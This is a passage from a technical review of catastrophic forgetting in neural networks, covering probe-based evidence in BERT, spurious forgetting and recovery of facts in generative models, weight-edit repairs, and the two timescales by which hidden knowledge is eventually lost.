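Before sequential fine-tuning, probe accuracy fell over the first 128 steps of pretraining and rose from step 1,000 onwards. In the two smallest models it fell again between step 10,000 and the end, but fine-tuning removed that dip. Sequential fine-tuning raised probe accuracy for copies from nearly every pretraining step.

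A probe can score high on CLINC150 even if the encoder has stored almost nothing about the tasks. A transformer with random weights still turns texts with different words into different vectors, and requests about credit limits and about the weather share few words, so a probe can learn the request types from these differences. Hewitt and Liang found the same pattern with parts of speech, where a linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network and 97.2% on ELMo's first layer. Zheng and colleagues conclude that resistance to forgetting comes from the transformer architecture as well as from pretraining, but differences in wording could also explain the CLINC150 result.

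A gain in probe accuracy from fine-tuning doesn't prove that knowledge was kept either. Comparing accuracy before and after 15 tasks can't show which task produced the gain, and on FewRel the first task accounted for essentially all of it. Comparing against a network with random weights controls for what the architecture and the probe contribute, but not for what the encoder learned from the other tasks in the sequence.

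### Little may be lost because little was learned

Hess and colleagues addressed that gap with image networks. They divided the 100 classes of MiniImageNet, a collection of small photographs, into 20 tasks of five classes each. They trained an 18-layer network from random weights on 19 of the tasks and kept the last as an unseen test. Each probe chose only among the five classes of one task.

They measure forgetting relative to what the network gained from the task. With P(t,j) as the probe accuracy on task j after training on task t, relative forgetting is

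F = (P(j,j) − P(t,j)) / (P(j,j) − P(j−1,j))

The denominator is the rise in probe accuracy while the network trained on task j. Suppose a probe scores 70% on a task just before the network trains on it, 85% just after and 71% at the end. The output layer's accuracy goes from 20%, which is chance, to 85% and back to 20%. Output forgetting is 65 points and representation forgetting is only 14, but the representation has lost 14 of the 15 points it gained during training on the task.

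The real networks behaved much like this. They lost nearly all of the gain in their representations as well as in their outputs, except on the first few tasks, where the loss in the representations levelled off after one or two more tasks.

To explain the exception, Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. This control can't remember the omitted task, but it can learn anything that the task shares with the others. For the first nine tasks, the full network's probe led the control's by 12 to 23 points right after training on the task, but by only 0.1 to 2.3 points at the end of the sequence. The average lead shrank from 15.4 points to 1.0, so about 7% of it remained. Even this remainder is uncertain, because the standard errors are about as large as most of the final differences. Most of what seemed to survive from the early tasks was information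 that later tasks could also have taught.

The lost knowledge would have helped on the unseen task. Hess and colleagues also saved a copy of the network after every task and trained one probe on the combined representations of all the copies, an ensemble that cannot forget. On the unseen task, its probe accuracy was 36.5 points higher than that of a network with random weights, compared with 24.9 points higher for ordinary sequential fine-tuning. The result held when they compressed the combined representation to the size of a single copy's.

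These small image networks started from random weights, so pretraining might still protect BERT. Hess and colleagues also tested a pretrained image network. Its representation was good at the start but quickly lost this advantage in sequential training, even though the pretraining images closely resembled the task images. The training conditions were quite different from BERT's, however. Each image task had only 2,500 training images, which the network went through 50 times, whereas BERT went through 115,000 texts per dataset once.

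Training on the datasets raised BERT's probe accuracy by 13 to 24 points, and at the end of the sequence the old datasets still scored well above the pretrained floor. But Tao and colleagues had no control model that skipped the probed dataset and trained on the others, so part of that margin may come from the other datasets. The lowest retained share in their results was 55%, for Yahoo in the order that began with DBPedia, where probe accuracy ended at 64.4% against a ceiling of 75.1%. If a hypothetical BERT that skipped Yahoo scored 53% on it at the point where Yahoo would have come, and 58% at the end, the lead over this control would have shrunk from 22.1 points to 6.4, and the share kept from Yahoo itself would be 29%.

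### Related tasks refresh each other

The pretrained floor is least reliable for Amazon and Yelp, which share their rating labels. Two of Tao and colleagues' four task orders provide a natural experiment on this. Amazon came fourth in both, followed by Yahoo's question topics in one and the Yelp reviews in the other. The table gives the retained share on Amazon, calculated from their published scores. It omits BERT-small because its ceiling on Amazon looks too low.

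| Model | Yahoo follows Amazon (%) | Yelp follows Amazon (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 35 | 85 |
| BERT-mini | 26 | 89 |
| BERT-medium | 50 | 97 |
| BERT (base) | 72 | 97 |
| BERT-large | 88 | 97 |

The smallest model, BERT-tiny, gives the clearest evidence. In the order that ended with Yelp, it kept none of its gain on DBPedia and 19% of its gain on Yahoo, but 85% of its gain on Amazon. Because it forgot so much of the other two tasks, much of its Amazon score probably came from training on Yelp, although the earlier parts of the two orders also differ.

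The same doubt applies to the ordinary BERT's 97%. If a BERT trained on the other four datasets but never on Amazon also ended at 61.75%, nothing specific to Amazon would have survived, and the share would be zero. The true share could be anywhere from zero to 97%.

AG News and Yahoo also overlap. When Zheng and colleagues combined them in a single sequence, they removed three Yahoo topics (sports, business and finance, science and mathematics) because they duplicated AG News classes. Tao and colleagues kept all ten Yahoo topics. The overlap doesn't seem to have helped much, since BERT kept only 55% and 68% of its gain on Yahoo in the two orders where AG News came later. Shared labels may matter more than shared subjects, but four orders are too few to establish that.

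### One probe per task hides confusion between tasks

A probe that Tao and colleagues trained on AG News only has to tell sports from business, world news and science. It isn't tested on separating a tennis report from encyclopedia entries on athletes. If sequential training had made the representations of news stories and those entries overlap, the probe could still score well as long as the four news topics stayed separate.

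Zheng and colleagues trained a single probe for all classes, and its results answer this objection. It still scored 91% on CLINC150 and 77% on FewRel at the end of the sequence, so the tasks had not merged. FewRel is the better evidence because pretraining had already separated the CLINC150 classes.

Joint probes train on mixed data from all tasks, so they can learn boundaries between tasks that the model could never learn from one task at a time. A high score shows only that a probe can find those boundaries in the representations. Hess and colleagues rejected probes that cover all classes learned so far because the test gets harder with every new task. Zheng and colleagues keep the difficulty constant by including the classes of future tasks from the start.

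Researchers can get both measurements from one joint probe by scoring it once with all classes allowed and once with only the classes of the correct task. If it classifies 70% of news stories correctly in the first case and 76% in the second, six percentage points of its error come from confusion between tasks. Tao and colleagues report only separate probes, and Zheng and colleagues report only joint ones, so neither set of results allows this split.

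The usual ceiling for a joint probe, a model trained on all the data together, is also too high for measuring forgetting. In *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to sort clean handwritten digits into odd and even, and then noisy digits into small and large. They tested it on sorting noisy digits into odd and even. An ensemble of saved copies beat the sequentially trained network, but a network that trained on both tasks together in the second stage did better than both. Since the ensemble forgets nothing, the remaining gap must come from never having seen the two kinds of data at the same time. The ensemble is therefore the fairer ceiling for a joint probe on BERT.

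### Information that nothing uses

Even with better baselines, a high probe score doesn't show that the model's own predictions depend on the information the probe finds. Belinkov's review explains that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so the score shows only that the representations correlate with the labels. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which some property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task, but probes could sometimes predict the property anyway. Another study in the review found that the layers where probes did best were not the ones that mattered most in fine-tuning. But Belinkov also cites evidence that models tend to rely on properties that are easy to extract.

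After sequential fine-tuning, BERT's answers on old tasks clearly make little use of the old information. It is unclear whether a new probe relies on the same features as the old output layer or on others that happen to predict the labels. Suppose the old output layer recognised sports stories by a general feature for competition, and later training erased that feature. A probe could still identify the stories from traces of words such as "goal" and "coach", and its high score would be mistaken for evidence that the old knowledge was kept.

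Measurements by Trivedi and Melwani show why a probe might score well by using different features from the original ones. In their image network, the main directions of the first task's representations before and after training on later tasks were on average 79 degrees apart, close to perpendicular. The 300 most important original directions captured 58.3% of the final representation, measured by squared length. The last layer of a standard network of this type has 512 entries, so 300 random directions would capture about 58.6%. The overlap was above chance only for smaller sets, such as the top ten directions, where it was 9.9% compared with 2.0% by chance. Trivedi and Melwani take the high probe score despite this rotation as a sign that the old knowledge is spread over many dimensions, but a probe that had found different features could produce the same result.

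The difference matters for the claim that BERT remembers the task, but it hardly matters to a developer who only wants the old task to work again, because a new output layer repairs the model either way.

Researchers can delete information to test whether a model uses it, but removing a single direction does not test whether the information is necessary, as the full title of *Refit the Probe* states. The same information may be readable from other directions, so researchers have to train a new probe after each removal. Another option is to translate the new representations back into the old ones with a matrix and reuse the old output layer. Although the matrix is trained without labels, it could learn the task indirectly, because for BERT it has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights and the old representations it learns to reproduce already separate the classes. A fair test would apply the same procedure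 to an encoder that never trained on the task.

### A BERT experiment that would meet these objections

The five datasets and four orders of Tao and colleagues would do, because the results could then be compared with theirs. For each order, the experiment would have five steps:

1. Fine-tune BERT on the five datasets in a row without replay, and save the whole model after each one.
2. For every dataset except the last, return to the copy saved just before it, skip that dataset and train on the rest, with the same texts in the same order. These runs are the never-trained controls.
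3. Train a joint linear probe for all 33 classes on every saved encoder, using 10, 100, 1,000 and all available texts per class. Score it with all classes allowed and with only the classes of the correct dataset.
4. Compare each full run with its control, and use an ensemble of the saved encoders as the ceiling for the joint probe.
5. Translate the final representations of both runs back into those the full run had just after learning the dataset, and apply the output layer saved at that point. Then retrain both models on a few hundred old texts and count the steps that each needs to reach the same accuracy.

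The main result would be the share of the lead that survives. Let P be the probe accuracy on dataset j in the full run and Q the accuracy in the run that skipped it:

kept share = (P(end) − Q(end)) / (P(after j) − Q(after j))

In the image networks of Hess and colleagues, the average lead at the end was 7% of the average lead right after training. If this ratio were near one for BERT, it would mean that BERT had kept what it learned from that dataset. A ratio near zero, with high scores in both runs, would mean that the accuracy came from pretraining, the other datasets or the probe. If the full run led only when the probe had few labelled texts, BERT would have kept an advantage that doesn't show when the probe is trained on the whole dataset.

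Researchers should also run a control that skips both review datasets, Amazon and Yelp, because a BERT that skips only Amazon still learns to rate reviews from Yelp. Comparing the two controls would show how much of the Amazon probe score can come from training on Yelp.

The controls would not take much computing. Skipping the first dataset means training on the four after it, skipping the second means training on the three after it, and so on, which adds ten rounds of training to the original five. With four orders and three repetitions, that makes 180 rounds of 115,000 texts each, not counting the extra control for the reviews. The order that began with DBPedia is a good place to start, because BERT lost more on Yahoo in that order than on any dataset in any other. If the BERT that skipped Yahoo ended near 64% on it, the 55% that appeared to survive would not be memory of Yahoo.

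## Do generative language models hide old knowledge or lose it?

A BERT classifier has separate weight vectors for each task's classes, so researchers can replace them and test whether the encoder still supports an old task. A generative model instead uses the same output layer for every task, with one weight vector for each token in the vocabulary. To look for knowledge that no longer appears in the model's answers, researchers briefly retrain it on old material, change the prompt, or edit its weights or hidden vectors.

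Probes still work on generative models when a question has a fixed set of answers. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2, a generative model with 7 billion parameters, on one of 21 two-choice tasks at a time, then trained it on the same questions with random labels. On some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on new questions fell towards the 50% expected from guessing. On others, such as physical common sense, the model still answered new questions correctly. A linear probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using a hidden layer did about as well after the random labels as before, even on tasks where the model's own answers had become useless. But the original fine-tuning had hardly changed the probe's accuracy either, so the surviving ability probably came from pretraining.

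### Inferring the wrong task

A generative model has to infer from the prompt which task it should perform. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, split its answer into two factors:

P(y | x) = Σ_θ P(y | θ, x) P(θ | x)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and θ a task. The first factor is the model's skill at the task, and the second is the probability that the model interprets the prompt as that task. Suppose a model writes a good summary 90% of the time when it interprets a prompt as a request for one, and never otherwise. If fine-tuning on true-or-false questions cuts the probability of that interpretation from 95% to 5%, the share of good summaries falls from about 86% to under 5%, although the model's skill has not changed.

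Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan proposed in 2024 that forgetting arises in how a model infers the task from its prompt, which would explain why a different prompt can restore a lost ability.

An earlier experiment shows how quickly a model can start to treat every prompt as the same task. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, fine-tuned mT5, a model with 13 billion parameters, to answer "True" or "False" when asked whether one sentence follows from another. After 300 training steps, the model also answered "True" or "False" to 90% of trivia questions, each asked in a prompt with one worked example. After 500 steps, it gave one of those two answers more than 99% of the time when asked for a translation into German.

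To find out what the model learns in the first training steps, Wang and colleagues compared the gradient on the real training data with the gradient on the same questions with shuffled labels. A model can learn the answer format from shuffled labels, but not which sentences follow from which. The two gradients pointed in almost the same direction at the start (cosine near 1), but their cosine fell to about 0.2 after 400 steps. The model therefore learned the answer format first and most of the task later.

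Their remedy stores the format outside the model, in a soft prompt, which is a short series of adjustable vectors in front of the input. They first train the soft prompt while the model stays frozen, then fine-tune the model with the prompt attached, and remove the prompt for other tasks. When asked to summarise a report of a Grand Prix, the ordinary fine-tuned model answered "True", while the model trained in two stages wrote a correct sentence. Two-stage training prevents most of the loss, but this does not prove that the ordinary fine-tuned model still had the skill.

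Jiang and colleagues tested this more directly. They gave a model prompts with several worked examples of a task and identified the ten attention heads (the parts that move information between words) with the largest effect on the right answer. The sum of these heads' average outputs is the task's function vector. They then fine-tuned four chat models on sequences of tasks and added the original model's function vector for an old task to one hidden layer. In one test, this raised the score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, by an average of 7.3 points. Subtracting the newest task's function vector raised another HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1.

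The same vector is used for every question, so it cannot supply individual answers. It can only change which ability the model applies, and the extra correct answers must come from knowledge that remains in the fine-tuned weights. The gains are somewhat overstated because Jiang and colleagues tried five layers and reported the best one.

Worked examples in the prompt do not always help. After Llama 2 was trained on a sequence of classification tasks, its HellaSwag score without examples fell from 57.9 to 47.4. With five examples it fell from 59.0 to 24.2, about the level of guessing among four options. The training had damaged the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) analyses a simplified attention model mathematically and finds that fine-tuning all its attention weights can damage this ability,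 while changing only the value matrix, which determines the content that attention passes on, preserves it.

### Retraining on half of the old facts

Relearning is the other common test. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), further training on part of the pretraining data quickly revived an ability that a fine-tuned model seemed to have lost. This result is hard to interpret if the retraining could have taught the ability from scratch.

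Zheng, Qiu and Ma, who had probed BERT and Pythia in 2023, ruled this out in a later experiment with Xidi Cai. For *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, they invented people with six attributes each, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. Training had three stages:

1. In pretraining, a model with random initial weights read statements about 100,000 of the people.
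2. The old task consisted of questions and answers about the same people. The model already knew the facts, so it only had to learn how to answer questions about them.
3. The new task consisted of questions and answers about 20,000 people it had never seen, so it had to learn the facts as well.

Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of the new task. To find out whether the facts had survived, the researchers took checkpoints from throughout training, retrained each one for a single pass on the questions about half of the old people, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on that other half was near 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and still 96% for the checkpoint from the end of the new task.

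This test avoids the main weakness of the BERT probes. A probe can learn what sports news looks like from its own training texts, but learning one invented person's birthday does not help predict anyone else's. The 96% result must therefore come from facts the model had stored before the retraining. The test does not show where in the model those facts are stored, because the retraining adjusts the whole model. It also provides little evidence about knowledge acquired in fine-tuning, since the old task was designed to add none.

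The researchers call this spurious forgetting and summarise it as task performance = task alignment + underlying knowledge, where task alignment is the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. The plus sign is misleading, because if the two simply added, a model with intact knowledge and no alignment would still perform fairly well. The collapse to 10% suggests that a correct answer needs both.

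To trace the loss of alignment, the researchers examined how the weights changed. The first 150 steps of the new task changed them in nearly the same directions as training on the old task had, which they interpret as undoing that training. Later steps moved the weights in very different directions, especially in the bottom layers and the input embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens), so the researchers froze both while the model learned the new task. The next table compares this method with others, in per cent.

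| Method | Old task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| EWC | 13.5 | 99.9 |
| LAMOL | 18.9 | 99.9 |
| Subtracting part of the early weight change | 22.6 | 99.4 |
| Bottom seven layers frozen, early stopping | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Replay of 20% of old data | 76.9 | 99.9 |
| Replay of 50% of old data | 80.6 | 99.9 |

Freezing did best among the methods that store no old data, but it closed only about 40% of the gap between sequential fine-tuning and the 96% that retraining reached. It also helps only when not too many layers are frozen. When Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters learned eight varied tasks, freezing three layers raised its average score from 47.4 to 53.2. In a sequence of fact-editing tasks, freezing one layer after the first task raised the success rate from 62.5% to 70.9%, while freezing six layers from the start lowered it to 51.5%.

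In BERT, by contrast, the upper layers changed most during fine-tuning. The researchers support their choice of the bottom layers with a bound on how far the final representation can shift in a simplified network of L layers:

shift ≤ L ε (1 + δ)^(L−1) ‖x‖

Here ε limits the change to each layer's weights, δ limits the size of those weights, and x is the input. Freezing any layer lowers the bound, so the preference for freezing the bottom layers is based on the measured directions of the weight changes, not on the bound.

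### Old facts that return without replay

In an experiment by Palit and colleagues, a model recovered forgotten facts while training only on new ones. They pretrained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B, until it recalled every fact. They split the possible answers for each attribute, such as hometown or employer, into two halves, and gave people in A answers from one half and people in B answers from the other. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

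Recall of A's facts collapsed to 12% within about 50 steps, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. In a second model with the feed-forward blocks that most transformers have, recall fell to 53%, climbed back to 93% and then declined to 75%. When the new answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly without first collapsing.

Since the training data contained no old facts, the recovery can only come from knowledge that survived the collapse. Even at its lowest point, when the first model recalled just 12% of A's facts, it ranked the right answer first among the answers from A's half for 86% of A's facts. To see how this can happen, suppose "Boston" is right and scores 5, "Denver" from the same half scores 3, and "Lisbon" from the other half scores 1. If training raises every answer in the other half by 6 points, the model outputs "Lisbon", but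 "Boston" still scores 2 points higher than "Denver".

### Why the facts disappear and return

Palit and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a much simpler model that stores each fact as a link between a key (such as a person's name and the attribute in question) and an answer. The key of fact i is

k_i = √α μ + √(1−α) e_i

where μ is a part that all keys share, e_i is a random part specific to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. In the transformer, the shared part corresponds to wording such as "The hometown of ... is", which is the same for everyone. The model multiplies the key by a weight matrix to get a hidden vector h_i, scales that vector to a fixed length and passes it to the output layer.

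A training step on the new facts changes the weight matrix, and so also moves the hidden vector of every old fact a. With learning rate η and n new facts, the change is

Δh_a = −(η/n) Σ_b (k_a · k_b) δ_b ≈ −η α δ̄

Here δ_b is the gradient of the error on new fact b with respect to its hidden vector, and δ̄ is the average of these gradients. The approximation holds because the specific parts of different keys are nearly perpendicular, so any two keys overlap by about α. The right-hand side does not depend on a, so all old facts move by the same vector, the common shift.

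The shift depends on shared keys, since it vanishes when α is zero. It lowers recall only if the new answers are also concentrated in one region. At first the model spreads its predictions for the new people over both halves, but all the right answers lie in one, so every error pushes towards that half. If the new answers come from both halves, most of this push cancels.

The recovery depends on normalization, the scaling to a fixed length. Let s be the size of the common shift and σ the size of the part of a hidden vector that is specific to its fact. Scaling multiplies the specific part by σ/√(s² + σ²) compared with its size when s is zero. A shift as large as the specific part leaves 71% of it, and one three times as large leaves 32%. This helps early in fine-tuning, when the specific parts of the new facts point to wrong answers. Once they point to the right ones, the shift gets in the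 way, and training reverses it. Palit and colleagues derive the speed of the shift as

ds/dt = α√d σ (σ γ_sh − s γ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

with d the number of entries in the hidden vector. The two margins, γ_sh and γ_ind, measure how far the shared direction and the specific parts favour the right new answers over the model's current predictions. Only the bracket sets the sign. With s and σ both 1, early values of 0.5 for γ_sh and −1 for γ_ind make the bracket 1.5, so the shift grows. When γ_sh has dropped to 0 and γ_ind has risen to 1, the bracket is −1 and the shift shrinks. Without normalization, the γ_ind term disappears, and the facts of A never recovered.

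The terms that the approximation drops cause the erosion. They differ between old facts and start small, but nothing in the equations counteracts them, so they accumulate as long as the new facts produce errors. When the model got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as that of a random new fact. When Palit and colleagues blocked the common shift throughout fine-tuning, the collapse disappeared, but recall after 5,000 steps was 45%, no better than the 51% without the block. The slow erosion causes the lasting loss, although the collapse looks worse. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* describes a similar slow loss in an artificial grammar.

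To test the explanation in the first transformer, they subtracted the average change in the scores of A's facts from each fact's score. The collapse disappeared, and only the slow decline remained.

### The same mismatch in a different place

BERT's old answers also fail because its representations and output layer no longer fit together. There, too, the representations of nearly all texts share a direction that lets new answers outscore the old ones. Zheng and colleagues found that the weight vectors of old classes in BERT classifiers can drift a long way. In Palit and colleagues' simple model, however, the weight vectors of the old answers changed by only about 5% during the collapse and 10% by the end of fine-tuning, compared with more than 60% for those of the new answers. Most of the movement was in the hidden vectors, which is closer to Tao and colleagues' account of old representations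 rotating away from nearly fixed weight vectors.

Restoring one group of weights at a time to its state before fine-tuning showed that 84% of the shift in the first transformer came from the attention value and output weights, which determine the content that attention passes on. Another 11% came from the query and key weights, which determine which words attention draws on. Changing only the value matrix, as Lee and colleagues advise, may therefore protect learning from examples in the prompt but leave stored facts exposed to the shift.

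A developer can repair BERT by giving the old task a new output layer. A generative model uses the same output layer for old and new facts, so a correction that makes the new answers less likely on old questions would also make them less likely on new questions, where they are correct. The repair has to distinguish old questions from new ones or change earlier layers of the network.

### Removing one direction from a real model

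In the experiments above, the researchers built the conditions for the collapse into the data. Palit and colleagues then turned to OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters pretrained on real text. They tracked 422 facts, such as where a company has its headquarters, of which the model recalled 87%. They fine-tuned it on new facts whose answers did not overlap with the old ones, in two versions:

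- **Invented people** had real employers, cities, countries and languages assigned at random, so a name gave no clue to the answers.
- **Real entities** were products whose manufacturers the model did not know. Here the subject gives a clue, since a car probably comes from a carmaker.

Recall of the old facts rose to about 93% in the first 30 steps because the training documents made the model more likely to continue a sentence with an answer. Recall then collapsed in both versions. With invented people, it partly recovered and then gradually declined. With real entities, it never recovered and kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact.

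The equation for the shift explains the difference. Training shrinks the shift back towards zero when the shared direction stops helping with the new facts. For real entities, the shared direction keeps helping, because the features products have in common narrow down the manufacturer. If γ_sh stays at 0.5 while γ_ind is 1, the shift settles at half the size of the specific part. Palit and colleagues caution that the two kinds of facts also differ in other ways.

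If the old facts were only hidden, removing the shift from the weights should bring them back. The change in any weight matrix since the start of fine-tuning can be written as a sum of simple matrices, each with one input direction and one output direction. Palit and colleagues removed the largest of these from each of 112 weight matrices, which typically accounted for about 15% of the change by squared size. The next table gives recall in per cent.

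| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, edited | New facts, as trained | New facts, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real entities | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real entities | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Removing a random matrix of the same size had no effect. For real entities, recall had fallen from 87% to 55% by step 400, and the edit restored 24 of the 32 lost points, so at least three quarters of that loss was hidden rather than erased. For invented people, the edit restored 83% of the loss at step 80 but only 65% at step 400, which fits a slow erosion. The remaining knowledge may still be in the model, because one direction per matrix may not capture the whole shift.

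Subtracting the entire weight change would restore every old fact but lose the new ones, because it returns the model to its starting point. Palit and colleagues therefore compared the edited and ordinary models when both recalled equally many new facts. With real entities and 34% of new facts recalled, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the ordinary one 73%. At 66%, the figures were 79% and 72%. So the edit does more than undo training, though its advantage was smaller once the models had learned more new facts.

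### Removing everything except the largest directions

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) repaired models with almost the opposite edit. They kept the largest components of the weight change and removed the many small ones, which they regard as noise from training on small batches. For a square matrix, their method drops every component below about 2.9 times the median size. They applied it to two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on seven tasks, and measured nine other abilities such as mathematics and general knowledge.

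Fine-tuning had lowered 30 of the 126 combinations by at least three points. The edit recovered 81% of that loss on average, kept 73% of the accidental improvements elsewhere and preserved 97% of the accuracy on the new task. Averaging the old and new weights recovered nearly as much of the loss (76%) but kept only 56% of the improvements.

The two results can both hold, because what the largest component carries changes during fine-tuning. In Palit and colleagues' first transformer, the effect of removing it was closely aligned with the common shift when the collapse was deepest (a cosine of 0.75), but much less so after 1,200 steps (0.22). Abro and Tahir edited models at the end of fine-tuning, when the largest components may mostly carry the new task. They also measured broad skills rather than facts. Both edits need a copy of the original weights, so neither shows how much someone with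 only the fine-tuned model could recover.

### When the model has no room

These repairs do not imply that every loss is reversible. Marek and colleagues found that small models trained for a long time had to overwrite old knowledge to learn more, even with a penalty on changes to their old predictions. A model trained on about 17,000 tokens of English and Spanish per parameter could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, however strong the penalty. A model trained on only 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English.

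When a model has spare capacity, text it generates itself can serve as replay data. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion parameters to write code in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They had the original model generate text from an empty prompt and penalised the fine-tuned model for changing its predictions on that text. Its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge hardly fell, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered them. For a model near its capacity, such replay can only adjust how much old knowledge the model loses in learning the new.

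## When does hidden knowledge become lost knowledge?

Knowledge that no longer shows in a model's answers can survive in its representations, but further training may still erase it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* studies this process in small transformers that learned an artificial language. Because the researchers wrote the language's rules, they could check at any point which rules a model still used and which remained only in its representations.

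### A language with half its rules removed

The language has 24 symbols. To make a sentence, a program picks one symbol and replaces it with a pair of symbols, then replaces each of those with a pair, and so on for four rounds, until it has 16 symbols. In each round, a symbol can be replaced by any of six pairs, which work like synonyms. No two symbols share a pair in the same round, so anyone who knows the rules can work backwards from a sentence to its starting symbol.

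The models had four layers and 12.6 million parameters, and trained for a million steps to predict the next symbol. The researchers then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol in every round and continued training on sentences built from the remaining pairs. This cut the number of possible sentences from about 11 trillion to about 340 million but added no new rules.

One probe tested the models' output by counting how often deleted pairs appeared in 8,192 sentences generated by each model. A second probe tested comprehension by replacing a pair in a sentence with a deleted synonym and comparing the model's vectors for the two versions just before the last symbol. A similarity near 1 means the model still treats the two pairs as equivalent. For comparison, the researchers also measured similarity after replacing a symbol with a different one.

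They also tracked the error in predicting the last symbol on three sets of test sentences:

| Test sentences | Early in fine-tuning | Much later |
|---|---|---|
| Kept pairs only | Error falls | Error stays low |
| Deleted pairs only | Error rises | Error keeps rising |
| Deleted pairs in the context, kept pairs leading to the last symbol | Error falls | Error rises |

The third set tests whether a model still understands a rule it has stopped using, because the model can predict the last symbol well only if it can interpret pairs that it no longer writes.

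The share of deleted pairs in the models' output soon fell from half to nearly zero. But the models' vectors for deleted and kept synonyms stayed almost identical for orders of magnitude more steps. When the vectors moved apart, the error on the third test set began to rise.

The rules closest to the finished sentence disappeared from the output first. With three pairs kept, the time until a rule disappeared grew roughly as 3^(ℓ/2), where ℓ is the rule's level counted from the bottom, so a rule at the top level lasted about five times (3^1.5) as long as one at the bottom. The researchers attribute this to the size of the first training signal, which is weaker for higher rules, but they can justify that explanation only for the lowest level. The representations, however, began to fail at about the same time at every level tested.

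Prompting did not restore the deleted pairs. When the researchers gave the models the first half of a sentence written partly with deleted pairs, the models almost always continued with kept ones. Most continuations still fitted the first half, so the models had processed its meaning. Much later in fine-tuning, many continuations no longer fitted.

The relearning test was less conclusive. After the models had stopped writing the deleted pairs, but before their representations failed, they relearned the rules above the lowest level faster than a new model learned them. By the end of fine-tuning, they relearned only the top rule faster. But relearning began to slow while a linear probe still scored close to 100%, because continued training kept making the deleted pairs less probable. Slow relearning therefore does not prove that the representations are gone. The test also used only one training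 run.

### Steady pressure and random drift

The researchers attribute the two losses to two kinds of weight change. The new training text never contains a deleted pair, so predicting one is always a mistake, and the gradient keeps pushing the weights in the same direction until the model stops making that mistake. Training on this text neither rewards nor penalizes the model for understanding deleted pairs, so the representations change only through random differences between training batches.

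With Adam, which these experiments used, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at every step, however large the gradient is. If the steps all point the same way, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their signs vary at random, most of them cancel and the distance is about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance d is therefore

t = d/η for a steady gradient

t = (d/η)² for noise

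Suppose that both losses occur once the weights have moved by 0.01:

| Learning rate | Steady gradient | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 steps | 10,000 steps |
| 0.0003 | 33 steps | 1,111 steps |

Tripling the learning rate makes old knowledge disappear from the outputs three times sooner and from the representations nine times sooner. This shortens the period in which the knowledge is hidden but still intact.

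The researchers tested this with learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. As predicted, the curves for writing deleted pairs coincided when plotted against ηt, and those for the representations coincided when plotted against η²t. The distance of the weights from their pretrained values also grew roughly as √t late in training.

A second experiment showed that the continuing pressure against deleted pairs did not destroy the representations. Its training error ignored any wrong symbol whose score was more than 8 below the highest. The share of deleted pairs stopped falling at a small value, but the representations failed on the same schedule as before.

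If drift causes the loss, holding the weights near their starting point should prevent it. A strong enough pull towards the pretrained weights kept the linear probe's accuracy close to 100% throughout fine-tuning. The models stopped writing deleted pairs just as quickly, since this takes only a small change in the weights.

### English without French

To see whether the pattern holds for natural language, the researchers trained a model with 34 million parameters on documents in which each sentence was randomly in English or French. They then continued training it on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped writing French.

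To test whether the model still understood French, researchers compared its vector for a French sentence with its vector for the same sentence with the middle words shuffled. A model that can no longer make sense of the sentence should produce similar vectors for both. The similarity rose rapidly only after about 100 fine-tuning steps. Until then, a coherent French passage also helped the model predict the next English sentence as much as an English passage did. This benefit then shrank and had almost disappeared by the end of fine-tuning.

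The researchers then resumed training the model on both languages, starting from several points in the English-only phase. From step 100, it recovered its French almost immediately. From step 1,000 onwards, it needed almost as long to relearn French as a model that had trained only on English needed to learn it, so the model had by then lost most of its knowledge of French, not just hidden it. Models trained on English and Turkish, which have less grammar in common, showed the same two stages.

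However, the gap between the stages was much shorter than in the artificial language, and the researchers used only one fine-tuning learning rate. The experiment therefore supports the order of the two losses but does not test whether noise caused the second.

The results on larger pretrained models are weaker. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on Python files rewritten to follow a single convention for indentation or for formatting text, and found a similar separation only in limited cases.

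### What weight decay does to old classes

Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction ηλ at each step, where λ sets the strength of the decay. Lanzillotta and colleagues prove a theorem about how weight decay affects old classes in a classifier that trains on a new task without replay.

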